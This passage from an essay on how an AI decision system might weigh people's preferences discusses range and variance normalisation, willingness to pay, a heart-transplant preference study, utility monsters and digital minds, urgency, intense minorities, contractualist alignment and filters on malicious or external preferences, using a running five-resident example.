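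Suppose one person rates five of ten options 0 and the other five 1, so the standard deviation of their ratings is 0.5. Another person rates one option 0, one option 1 and the other eight 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.22. After variance normalisation, the gap between best and worst is 2 for the first person and about 4.5 for the second. Someone who sorts everything into acceptable and unacceptable therefore has less than half as much influence on a choice between the extremes as someone who reserves strong feelings for rare cases.

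With only three options, the change makes little difference to the residents. A neighbour's standard deviation is about 0.42 and resident 5's is about 4.11, which makes k about 1.02. The totals are 2.84 for A, 1.44 for C and −4.27 for B, so A wins again.

The case for variance normalisation rests on what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call equal say. They give two arguments. The first treats a person's utilities as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. Someone indifferent between all the options lies on a diagonal line and has no influence on the decision. The further a person is from that line, the more say they have, and their straight-line distance from it depends on the standard deviation of their utilities. But other ways of measuring distance lead to range normalisation or to a third method, so the argument depends on the choice of distance measure.

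The second argument is based on voting power. We start without knowing how influence is divided, give one party slightly more weight, and work out how much better the decision becomes by that party's own standards. Variance normalisation is the only method that makes this improvement equal for everyone. I find this argument more persuasive because it concerns what people get out of having a say, but it still assumes that equal say is the right goal. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, whose author had worked with all three, says that their search for a principled method had in a certain sense failed.

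### One decision or many

Both methods can be applied narrowly, to the options in a single decision, or broadly, to all the decisions a person might face. The narrow version is easy to use but has a serious flaw. If there are only two options, it gives everyone who isn't indifferent the same preference strength, however much they care, so the method becomes a majority vote. In the medical-records example, the plain sum favoured the 40 people who wanted privacy, by 80 to 60, because their preferences were stronger. Under narrow normalisation, sharing wins by 60 to 40.

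Majority votes can also produce cycles. Suppose three people rank three options X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A system that normalised each pair separately would choose in the same cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method of this statistical kind leads to such cycles.

They prefer the broad version, which equalises the expected range or variance across all the sets of options that might come up. Suppose the residents face ten equally likely decisions, and each neighbour has a gap of 1 between the best and worst options in each. If resident 5 has a gap of 10 in the present decision and doesn't care about the other nine, resident 5's average gap is also 1, so no rescaling is needed, k stays at 10, and the system picks B. If resident 5 has a gap of 10 in all ten decisions, the method divides resident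 5's utilities by ten and the system picks A.

Broad normalisation therefore lets someone care much more about one decision than another, but not care more than other people overall. This restriction seems to me much more reasonable than treating every decision as equally important to everyone. But broad normalisation requires a probability for every decision that might arise and an estimate of everyone's preferences about each one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that this would be hard to use, since they only want a standard of correct choice, but an AI system would need a practical procedure.

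### Willingness to pay

Money seems to offer a ready-made unit. We could ask how much each resident would pay for one option over another, then add up the amounts. Payments can also discourage exaggeration, but here we use them only to measure strength.

The amount a person will pay for an option depends on how much they want it and how much they would miss the money. It is roughly the utility gap between the two options divided by the utility of a dollar to that person. Suppose each neighbour would pay 100 dollars to have A instead of B, and resident 5's utility gap really is ten times as large as each neighbour's. For simplicity, assume every dollar is worth the same to a given resident over the amounts involved.

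| Value of a dollar to resident 5, compared with a neighbour | Resident 5 would pay for B over A | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1,000 dollars | 400 | 1,000 | 880 | B |
| Twice as much | 500 dollars | 400 | 500 | 580 | C |
| Ten times as much | 100 dollars | 400 | 100 | 340 | A |

Resident 5's preference is equally strong in all three rows. When measured by payments, however, that preference will look weaker if resident 5 is poor and may look stronger than it is if resident 5 is rich. Adding up payments amounts to weighting each person's utility by how little a dollar matters to them, so it tends to give the rich more influence.

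We could correct for this by multiplying each payment by the value of a dollar to the person paying. But we would then need to know how much more a dollar matters to one person than to another, which is the kind of comparison we were using money to avoid. Giving everyone the same number of tokens to spend would remove the effect of wealth, but it is another form of normalisation, since everyone would have the same total influence to spread over their preferences.

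### A current use: heart transplants

Researchers already normalise preferences when they build systems for real decisions. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare pairs of possible results for the whole transplant system, to set an objective for a system that allocates donor hearts. Each result had six measures, including years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients. The 26 respondents came from academic communities and answered an average of about 40 questions each.

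The researchers used the answers to estimate six weights for each respondent, one for each measure. Doubling all six would not change any of a respondent's answers, so the researchers could estimate only the weights' relative sizes. They therefore scaled each respondent's weights so that their squares added up to 1, then averaged each weight across respondents. After they rescaled the six averages to add up to 1, years of life gained had the largest weight, 0.37, followed by waiting-list survival at 0.28.

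They then trained an allocation policy on the averaged objective and tested it on simulated transplants based on historical data. The trained policy achieved 95 per cent of the value of an ideal policy given knowledge of the future, compared with 66 per cent for the current US policy. Both figures measure value by the averaged objective, so they can't be used to judge whether the averaging was fair.

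The scaling removes any difference in how much respondents care overall. Two respondents who make the same trade-offs between the six measures have identical influence, even if one would give up a great deal to improve the system and the other barely minds. Overall concern could still affect who took part. The researchers excluded people who didn't finish, who left after about eight questions on average. These people may have cared less than those who stayed, or had less time.

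The choice of scale matters even among people who finish. Suppose one respondent cares only about the first of two measures and another cares about both equally. If we make each person's weights add up to 1, they are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the average gives the first measure 75 per cent of the total. If we scale the weights to unit length instead, the second person's become about (0.71, 0.71), and the first measure's share falls to about 71 per cent, because unit length gives more total weight to people with broad concerns. Zilberstein and colleagues say that averaging requires a common normalisation and that weights adding up to 1 would also work.

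Equal influence seems reasonable for this survey, because the respondents were judging how a public system should work. It would be harder to defend if the researchers pooled the preferences of patients waiting for a heart with those of people who would never need one. Their method also avoids one weakness of range normalisation, because they asked about hypothetical results instead of a fixed list of policies, so adding a new policy later does not change anyone's weights.

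### Whether normalisation discards what is at stake

The main objection to normalisation is that it prevents one person from dominating by ignoring real differences in what people stand to gain or lose. Suppose resident 5 needs B for medical reasons and k really is 10. Range normalisation picks A, which has a true total of 4, over B, which has 10. It would still pick A if k were 1,000. At the other extreme, a tiny change in feeling can take a person from no influence to full influence, because someone exactly indifferent has no effect on the result, while someone who barely prefers one option gets the full range from 0 to 1.

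How damaging this objection is depends on the aim of normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possible aims. One is to discover how people's preferences compare. The objection defeats this use of range normalisation, since we have no reason to believe that everyone's best and worst options are equally far apart. Another aim is to be fair even if some people's preferences really are stronger, for instance by stopping a utility monster from deciding everything. Someone with this aim already accepts that the rule will ignore real differences, and has to argue that fairness is worth the loss.

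The third aim is to reach an acceptable agreement when there is no fact about how people's preferences compare. The objection has little force here, because there is no real difference to discard. But denying that there is any such fact is a strong form of scepticism. Most people are confident that losing a home matters more to its owner than losing a parking space matters to a neighbour, even if they couldn't say by how much.

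A system that maximises total utility may not need an exact value for k. Suppose the evidence about resident 5's illness shows only that k is between 3 and 15. The system can't tell whether B or C has the larger total, because that depends on whether k is above or below 7. But it can rule out A, which has the largest total only if k is below 2. Range and variance normalisation both lead to A, so even a rough comparison between people would work better here than either method.

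## Whether a stronger preference deserves more weight

Suppose better evidence establishes beyond dispute that resident 5 prefers B to A ten times as strongly as each neighbour prefers A to B. The system can now add up utilities and get a meaningful total. The neighbours can accept this and still object that caring ten times as much should not give resident 5's preference ten times the weight.

### When one party outweighs everyone else

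Under an equally weighted sum, one party prevails over everyone else in a choice between two options whenever its utility gap is larger than all of theirs combined. Against *n* opponents who each have a gap of 1, any gap above *n* is enough. Resident 5, with a gap of 10, would prevail over nine such neighbours, tie with ten and lose to eleven, but would prevail over the eleven with a gap of 12. Unless gaps are capped, a large enough one can outweigh any number of opponents.

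A cap, such as the one range normalisation imposes, protects a group from being outweighed by one person only if its members care enough. If no gap can exceed 10, eleven neighbours with gaps of 1 will always outweigh a single opponent. But 999 neighbours with gaps of 0.01 total only 9.99, so an opponent with a gap of 10 would outweigh them. This may be acceptable, since few people would want 999 faint objections to block something that one person badly needs.

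A compromise option makes it harder for one resident to dominate. If A and B were the only options, resident 5 would get B with any gap above 4. With C available, the gap has to be above 7, as before.

### The utility monster

Nozick's utility monster, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the extreme case of intense preferences dominating the sum. Suppose an apple gives an ordinary person 1 unit of utility and gives the monster 100. Maximizing total utility then means giving the monster every apple until one more would be worth less than 1 unit to it, however many people are hungry. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, quote Nozick's complaint that utilitarianism seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

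One reply is that our intuitions fail at such magnitudes. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. If so, our outrage at feeding the monster may be a reaction to something we can imagine, such as a greedy human. But Parfit also thought that a large enough population could produce similar results, and we can imagine a large population.

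This reply doesn't help much with resident 5, because a ratio of ten is easy to imagine. Someone in severe pain may want the last painkiller ten times as much as someone with a mild headache, and most people would side with the stronger preference. They would be less sure if the stronger preference were for a better view from the window. When preferences are of ordinary strength, our intuitions seem to depend on what the preference is for as well as how strong it is.

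A utilitarian can also accept Nozick's conclusion. If the monster really would lose so much by going without, refusing it protects a small benefit for ourselves by imposing an enormous loss on someone else, and our dislike of this result doesn't refute it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if such beings existed, a simple utilitarian would have to accept that people ought to give them everything and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful.

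### Digital minds with very large claims

Shulman and Bostrom argue that such beings could one day exist as digital minds, conscious minds that run on computers. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might become one by living on very little, or by thinking thousands of times faster than a human and so having thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure, because an injury can end all of an animal's chances to reproduce within moments, while no single meal matters as much. A designer would not have to copy that imbalance, so a digital mind might also feel more intense pleasures.

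If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, the same amount of energy would sustain 120 times as much life when used for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this creates a problem for non-utilitarians too. Someone who believes only that the state should help those in greatest need, without discrimination, might have to accept that most of its aid should go to digital minds.

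These routes mostly concern well-being. It is harder to give a digital mind a superhumanly strong preference, because the strength of different minds' preferences can be compared only on a shared scale. Shulman and Bostrom note that methods designed to give everyone an equal say, such as variance normalisation, mostly rule out super-beneficiaries of this kind. But they object that these methods might give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind, and that the methods ignore the emotional signs people normally use to judge how badly someone wants something. The methods also give powerful agents no more weight than weak ones, so the powerful may see no reason to cooperate. Weighting people by bargaining power would solve this problem, but Shulman and Bostrom think it comes perilously close to "might makes right".

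Equal weights offer little protection against a mind that can copy itself. Suppose the system rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and, as a result, picks A. Now suppose resident 5 is a digital mind that makes seven copies of itself. The eight identical minds contribute 8 to B and 4.8 to C. With the neighbours' utilities included, the totals are 4 for A, 8 for B and 7.6 for C, so the system now picks B. The copying has the same effect as multiplying resident 5's utilities by eight. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes such copies might have to share their voting power with them.

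*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the case where a single being outweighs many people with the case where many beings do so collectively. The distinction matters for the neighbours' complaint. If eight separate residents had wanted B, the four neighbours would have lost to a majority, which most people accept as normal. Copies are harder to judge, because one party can create its own majority.

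Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. Measured by total well-being, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It may also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world astronomically richer. A system that maximised total well-being would still reject the split, because giving super-beneficiaries everything would produce about 0.01 per cent more. Shulman and Bostrom therefore defend compromise on other grounds, namely doubt about which moral theory is right, respect for differing moral views, and the need to avoid conflict.

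### Strength and urgency

*Preferences An Introduction and a Short Bibliography* includes two mottoes that represent the extremes in this dispute. John Rawls wrote, "Desires and wants, however intense, are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice." He compared a compelling desire to a strong conviction, whose strength doesn't make it true. William James suggested, in a rhetorical question, that any demand, however slight, ought to be satisfied for its own sake.

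Scanlon's *Preference and urgency* (1975) gives the best-known argument for Rawls's side. A standard for comparing what different people gain and lose is subjective if it depends only on their preferences, and objective otherwise. Scanlon argues that subjective standards give strongly counterintuitive answers about which claims are most urgent.

Scanlon's example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Suppose the man's preference for having the monument has a strength of 10, and his preference for eating well rather than badly has a strength of 6. A stranger's preference for eating well also has a strength of 6. If we can help only one of them, and we help whoever has the stronger preference, we should pay for the monument. Scanlon thinks the man's claim on others for help with his monument need not be as strong as a claim for help in getting enough to eat.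 Better measurement would not remove this objection, because in the example the man really does want the monument more.

Someone who prefers the subjective standard can reply that an objective one lets other people decide what matters in the man's life. Harsanyi defended a principle of preference autonomy, which holds that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good or bad for them. An AI system that overrode those preferences would need a list of urgent interests, and the list would reflect the values of whoever wrote it. Scanlon admits that the reasons for using objective standards seem inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, we might say that food matters more because it is a need, and then define a need as whatever has an urgent claim.

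However, an objective standard could determine how much help each person is owed, while that person's preferences determine how to use it. We could give the man as much as we would give anyone else who was hungry and let him spend it on stone. He could then decide how to live, but he couldn't demand more from others just because he cares more. This works well for money and other resources that people can use separately, but the residents must share one option, so the system still has to decide how much weight to give resident 5's strong preference.

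### Expensive tastes

Ronald Dworkin raised a related problem in 1981 with the example of Louis, who deliberately cultivates a taste for expensive things. If society tries to make everyone equally well off, it has to give Louis more money once ordinary goods no longer satisfy him. Other people then pay for a taste he chose to develop, which seems unfair.

This objection applies to equal welfare, but not directly to the utilitarian sum. Suppose we have 110 dollars to divide between Louis, who gets 1 unit of utility from every 10 dollars of champagne, and a friend, who gets 1 unit from every dollar of beer. To give them equal utility, we would give Louis 100 dollars and the friend 10, so that each gets 10 units. To maximise the sum, we would give the friend all 110 dollars, because each dollar produces more utility for the friend than for Louis. Maximising the sum therefore disadvantages people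 whose tastes cost more to satisfy.

But the sum does reward Louis if he cultivates a stronger preference. Suppose resident 5 used to care about B as little as the neighbours care about A, then spent two years developing a passion for it. Resident 5 would have lost with a gap of 1 but gets B with a gap of 10, so the neighbours lose A because of a change that resident 5 made deliberately. They can reasonably say that people should bear the consequences of preferences they choose to strengthen.

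This argument is much weaker when the preference isn't chosen. G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 with the example of Paul, who loves photography, and Fred, who loves fishing. Fred can easily afford fishing, but Paul can't afford photography. Paul also hates fishing and couldn't have helped hating it. Cohen thought that Paul's expensive taste was bad luck and that an egalitarian should subsidise it.

Dworkin thought instead that a craving can be like a handicap if the person wishes they didn't have it, but that people should take responsibility for tastes they endorse, even if they never chose them. A photographer who is glad to love photography can't easily call that love an affliction. This seems right about how Paul sees his own life, but it doesn't obviously follow that he should bear the whole cost. People often endorse preferences they got from their upbringing, and they may have had no real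 opportunity to develop others.

Either view requires information that utilities don't contain. To apply Cohen's test, an AI system would need to know how resident 5 came to want B, and to apply Dworkin's, whether resident 5 is glad to want it. The tests can also give different answers for digital minds. If a company designs a mind with an extremely strong preference, the mind never chose the preference but may fully endorse it. The mind would then be responsible for the resulting burden on others under Dworkin's test but not under Cohen's, although the company seems most responsible.

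### Majorities that barely care

The objections so far have favoured the neighbours, but a rule that ignores how strong preferences are can be just as unfair to people with a lot at stake. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether majority rule still makes sense when a minority cares much more about the result than the majority does. Willmoore Kendall and George Carey returned to this question in 1968 as a general problem for democratic theory.

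Suppose a town votes on a road that would save 990 commuters two minutes a day but destroy the homes of ten other people. Each commuter's preference has a strength of 0.01, and each homeowner's has a strength of 10. The road wins the vote 990 to 10, but it loses if we add up the strengths, because the homeowners' total is 100 and the commuters' is 9.9. Here, taking strength into account seems clearly better than ignoring it.

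There is also a practical reason to take strength into account. A minority that keeps losing on the matters it cares about most may stop accepting the system's decisions, while a majority that barely cares has little reason to resist if it loses. This gives the majority an incentive to compromise, but it also gives minorities an incentive to threaten resistance, and people's willingness to make threats is a poor guide to how much they stand to lose.

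Dahl doubted that constitutional rules could solve the problem. The United States Senate gives every state two seats, which protects people in small states whether they feel strongly or not, but doesn't protect an intense minority spread evenly across the country. A supermajority requirement helps anyone who wants to keep things as they are, including people who barely care. An AI system that could estimate the strength of each person's preferences would have information that these rules don't use. But it could also favor a minority that intensely wants to dominate others, so better information would not be enough.

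Once the town has more than 10,000 commuters, the sum no longer protects the homeowners, because the two-minute savings outweigh the ten homes. Scanlon later used a similar case to argue against adding up small benefits. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an accident traps Jones in a television transmitter room, where he is receiving painful electric shocks. To rescue him at once, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought the station should do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

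A rule that compares individual losses in this way protects both Jones and the homeowners because it gives weight to the size of each person's stake. It only does not allow many small stakes to add up to a large one. Utilitarians reply that this has odd results in other cases, since people routinely accept a small risk of someone's death for many minor conveniences, such as faster roads.

An urgency standard would also protect the homeowners, since almost everyone agrees that losing a home is serious. But it might fail a minority whose most important interest looks unimportant to others. Suppose the road would run through a burial ground that only ten people consider sacred. If the system treated their preference like the wish for a monument, it would give them little protection. Arguably, freedom to practise a religion is itself an urgent interest, and leaving a burial ground alone requires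 less of others than paying for a monument. Someone still has to recognise the interest as urgent, though, and the strength of the minority's preference may be the first sign that the majority has overlooked its urgency.

### Alignment with claims and principles

The same disagreement appears in work on what AI systems should aim at. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling criticise two common answers: that an AI system should do what people intend, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither gives enough guidance when a system affects many parties in different settings, and that both neglect the need to justify a system's actions to the people it affects, who may have very different values. They propose aligning AI systems with principles that come out of a fair process.

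On this approach, resident 5 would have to offer the neighbours a reason to accept B. Needing B to manage an illness could be such a reason, but wanting it ten times as much as the neighbours want A may not be, unless everyone has already agreed to a principle that gives stronger preferences more weight. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes one possible process for choosing principles, which Gabriel proposed in earlier work. People choose principles for AI without knowing what position they will occupy, so they can't tailor the principles to suit themselves. The process uses general principles because the public can understand and debate these more easily than a large dataset of individual decisions.

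A fair process can still lead to adding up everyone's utilities, as it does for Harsanyi's impartial observer, who chooses without knowing which person they will be. Whether people behind a veil of ignorance would give more weight to stronger preferences depends on how they treat risk and what they are allowed to know.

A principle can also take account of strength without letting the strongest party always win. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on using randomness in AI decisions, draws on John Broome's view that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. When people can't divide a good, a weighted lottery is one way to do this. If resident 5 has a claim of strength 10 to B and each of the four neighbours has a claim of strength 1 to A, the lottery gives B a chance of 10 in 14, or about 71 per cent, and A the rest. Adding up the strengths and choosing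 the larger total would give the neighbours no chance of getting A. But a claim is something others owe a person, so it may not be as strong or as weak as the person's preference. If resident 5's claim is no stronger than anyone else's, B's chance falls to one in five.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, makes a broader case against aggregation. It argues that what people tell an AI developer is evidence about what matters, but may be evidence about the wrong thing. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up their answers may show what users would enjoy, but not whether the model should write the stories, which also depends on the law and the writers' interests. The paper suggests that copyright holders might reasonably have a veto, however many users disagree.

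They accept that the strength of a preference can sometimes matter. In one footnote, they compare a person who finds wearing a mask inconvenient with someone who would become severely ill if that person went without one, and say that the preference against illness should intuitively count for more. They also allow that, when people disagree about whether something is harmful, a developer might give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. But they argue that such comparisons need a moral justification, which utility theory can't provide by itself.

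Their alternative is contractualist. Those affected by an AI system would negotiate standards for its role, which should be standards that nobody can reasonably reject. A personal assistant would serve its user within limits that protect others, while a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. No central system would have to estimate everyone's preferences or plan for all of society, tasks that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider computationally intractable and politically dangerous. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a separate paper with a similar title, applies a related idea to the written principles that developers use to train a model. One of the paper's tests draws on Rawls's view that a justifiable constitution must be acceptable to everyone under its authority.

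Defenders of aggregation can reasonably reply to the point about computation that a sum can be a standard for judging decisions without being a procedure that an AI system carries out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same distinction and accept that one might justify negotiated norms by their consequences. A utilitarian could therefore support vetoes, rights and role-specific rules on the grounds that they produce a larger sum than a system that tries to calculate it.

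The defenders can also ask what makes a rejection reasonable. If resident 5 rejects A because of an illness and a neighbour rejects B because of a slight inconvenience, contractualists will presumably side with resident 5. That requires judging one loss to be greater than the other, so they still compare people. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) makes the connection explicit by assuming that contractualism aims at mutual benefit, defined in terms of preferences or welfare, perhaps combined in some non-standard way. The contractualist can answer that comparing the seriousness of two complaints is much less demanding than putting every preference on one scale. This is true for the road and the ten homes, but less obviously true for A, B and C, where a small change in the comparison can change the choice.

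People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that a system could follow norms that people would agree to under suitable conditions, and that parties whose choices barely affect each other could run separate systems. They also expect people to agree on principles more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. Separate systems can't help the five residents, who must live with one choice, and following norms they would agree to requires someone to decide what those norms are.

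A real negotiation would also need a decision rule. If the decision must be unanimous, any resident can veto A, B or C, and the result depends on what happens if no option is accepted. If a majority is enough, the four neighbours can adopt a principle that favours A and ignore resident 5's illness.

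## Preferences about how other people fare

The neighbours have a reason to give way if resident 5 needs B to manage an illness, but not if resident 5 wants B because the neighbours will hate it. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recounts a similar case of Sen's, in which two people each have the same utility under either of two policies. Under one policy, the government taxes the richer person to help the poorer. Under the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one, and the torturer enjoys it. A rule that uses only utilities has to rate the policies equally. To distinguish them, a rule must also take into account what each preference is about.

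### Splitting a utility into parts

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own life, from external preferences, which concern what other people get or do. We can write the utility of a person i as a sum of such parts:

Uᵢ = Pᵢ + (aᵢⱼ × Pⱼ, added up over every other person j) + Mᵢ

Pᵢ is the personal part. Each aᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to person j's welfare, which here means j's own personal part. A positive weight makes the preference altruistic, like a mother's wish that her son do well, and a negative weight makes it antisocial, like a wish to see a rival fail. Mᵢ covers moralistic preferences, which are about how others behave rather than how well off they are. For example, someone may want the neighbours to stop reading a certain novel even if it does them no harm.

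Adding up everyone's utilities now counts each person's welfare once in their own utility and again in the utility of everyone else who cares about it. Its total weight is 1 plus the weights other people give it. If ten people like Sarah and each gives her welfare a weight of 0.1, her welfare counts double. If ten people dislike Tom and each gives his welfare a weight of −0.1, it has a total weight of 0. At −0.2 each, the total is −1, and the system can increase the sum by making his life worse, even though the designer gave everyone's utility equal weight.

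Bernard Williams used a similar case against utilitarianism. In his example, which Chang discusses, a prejudiced majority dislikes even knowing that a small minority is present. If the majority is large enough, the sum may be higher if the minority is removed.

Suppose 8 of resident 5's 10 units for B, and 5 of the 6 units for C, come from the neighbours losing what they want. These amounts are not proportional to the neighbours' losses, because resident 5 mostly enjoys seeing them miss their first choice.

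| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours together | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Resident 5, personal part | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Resident 5, antisocial part | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Total with every part | 4 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Total without the antisocial part | 4 | 2 | 3.8 |

Removing the antisocial part changes the choice from B to A. A filter on antisocial preferences would leave a sick resident's 10 unchanged, unlike range normalisation, and the system would pick B.

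### Harsanyi's exclusion of malice

Harsanyi, whose theorem is the best-known argument for adding up preferences, did not want to include all of them. In a 1977 essay, reprinted in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he first replaced people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. This removes mistakes, such as wanting the wrong medicine, but not malice, since a person can know everything about a rival and still want the rival to suffer.

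Harsanyi therefore added a second filter, which excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarians help other people out of goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, and all their preferences count except the hostile ones.

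This explains well why someone moved by goodwill would refuse to help a sadist, but it doesn't specify exactly which preferences to refuse. Harsanyi mentioned the philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, but noted that Nelson had given no clear test for telling them apart. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of the distinction would be a major step forward for utilitarianism, but he left that theory for another occasion.

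Harsanyi later made his filter much wider. In a footnote to *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, a 1992 lecture, he wrote that social utility should exclude all external preferences, citing a 1986 paper of his. This excludes kind preferences as well as malicious ones. Yet in the same lecture he insisted that altruism is real, and that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's sake. He kept such concern in the parents' own utility functions but left it out of the social sum.

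### Double counting

Excluding altruistic preferences makes more sense when we look at who benefits from counting them. Suppose two children need the last bed in a hospital. The bed is worth 8 to an orphan and 5 to a child with two devoted parents, each of whom gives the child's welfare a weight of 0.5. If we count the parents' altruism, the second child's claim rises to 5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 10, and the orphan loses the bed because they have no parents to add to their claim.

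The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that Harsanyi's reasoning should lead him to exclude all concern for others, because the sum already includes those people's welfare. Ng thought we should add up happiness instead of preferences. If the parents feel happier when their child recovers, that happiness counts as part of their own welfare. Any willingness to sacrifice some of their own happiness for the child adds nothing further.

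Switching to happiness does not clearly deal with resident 5, though. Someone who gloats over the neighbours' loss does feel pleasure, and that pleasure is not already counted in anyone else's happiness. So the double-counting argument gives no reason to exclude it, and a designer who wants to exclude it needs another argument, such as Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill.

### Equal concern

Dworkin objects to external preferences on grounds of equality. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), he argues that utilitarianism is attractive mainly because it weighs everyone's preferences equally. A constitution that counted Sarah's preferences twice would lose that appeal. Suppose the constitution counts everyone equally, but many people adore Sarah and strongly prefer that her preferences count twice. If officials include her admirers' preferences, Sarah gets much of the advantage the constitution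 was supposed to deny her.

Dworkin then makes a more ambitious argument, that utilitarianism contradicts itself if it counts such preferences. A utilitarian can be neutral between someone who likes poetry and someone who likes push-pin, a simple game, because utilitarianism favors neither. But a Nazi wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarianism implies that this is wrong, so it can't also require officials to work as hard for what the Nazi wants as for anything else.

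A utilitarian can reply that he takes the Nazi's disappointment into account without agreeing with him. Dworkin answers that counting the preference also gives officials a duty to satisfy it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) still doubts that there is a contradiction. If the Nazi's theory of justice satisfied the most preferences, a utilitarian would accept it only for that reason, which isn't the Nazi's own. This seems logically right, but the Jews in this society would still lose because others thought they should have less, and Dworkin's simpler point about equality still applies to that.

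Dworkin's remedy is to give people rights that override the sum. A right to political independence means that nobody gets less because others care less about them or think they deserve less. A right to moral independence means that nobody loses out merely because others think their way of life is degrading. The political theorist Robert Goodin called the removal of objectionable preferences "laundering" and distinguished input filters from output filters. An input filter removes some preferences before the system adds up the rest, while an output filter, such as a right, rules out certain results. Output filters don't require the system to measure how much of each preference is malicious. But someone has to define a right for every kind of result that malice might produce, and *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* notes that Dworkin's argument could generate so many rights that they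 make the idea of a right trivial.

### What the filters throw away

According to Dworkin, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that counting the preferences of Sarah's admirers does not count anyone twice, and that ignoring those preferences gives the admirers too little say. Dworkin replied that preferences differ from votes, because people who give Sarah their only vote have none left for themselves, while people who want her to do well still have all their other preferences at full strength.

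This is true of a plain sum, but not under range normalisation. Suppose an admirer's own interests span a range of 1 and hopes for Sarah add 9. Rescaling the total range to 1 shrinks the admirer's own interests to 0.1, so if the system then removes the part about Sarah, the admirer has a tenth of the usual say. A designer who uses both methods should therefore remove the external preferences before rescaling.

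Hart also denied that a minority is insulted when a majority's moral preferences outweigh its own, since it loses only because it has too few members. Dworkin thought it mattered whether the case against the minority would succeed without those moral preferences. If a ban on gay sex prevented violence, which he did not believe, gay people would be losing to other people's interest in safety. But if the ban wins only because the majority's disgust counts, they lose because others despise how they live. A designer can apply this test by rerunning the calculation without the external parts. For the five residents, the choice changes from B to A, so the case for B depended on ill will.

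Hart's next example was the 1967 repeal of England's laws against homosexual relationships. He suggested that support from liberals with no personal stake had been decisive, and asked how counting their preferences could violate anyone's equality. Dworkin replied that the liberals had argued for reform because it was just, not because many of them wanted it. The case for reform would have been as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had wanted it. A filtered sum can also favor reform, because it excludes the moral preferences of both the liberals and their opponents but still counts what gay people want for their own lives.

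It sometimes seems reasonable to count people's moral opinions. Gerald Dworkin (1990), in *Equal Respect and the Enforcement of Morality*, thinks that a government may often adopt a tax because most people regard it as fair. He also reports the legal scholar John Hart Ely's objection that Ronald Dworkin's rule would bar people from forming political preferences on utilitarian grounds, since those preferences take other people's preferences into account. Suppose a childless woman supports a new school because she has added up the benefits to families. The rule would exclude her preference, although she has reasoned as a utilitarian should.

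A defender of the rule can reply that leaving out her preference loses nothing, because the families' own preferences are already in the sum. This reply works only if the system counts everyone she cares about. Suppose each of the five residents would willingly give up 0.1 units of personal welfare to vaccinate children abroad. The children are not among the system's stakeholders, so vaccinating them lowers the sum of personal preferences by 0.5, and the system would reject a policy that all five residents want. Ronald Dworkin says his view would not stop a democracy from voting for foreign aid or for conservation that benefits later generations. An AI system with a strict filter could allow such policies by giving weight directly to the outsiders they affect.

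Russell proposes a narrower filter in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He calls a negative weight on someone else's welfare "negative altruism" and suggests that machines should ignore it, citing Harsanyi's argument from goodwill. Machines would still count positive weights, so the residents could pay for the vaccines, but the orphan would still lose the hospital bed.

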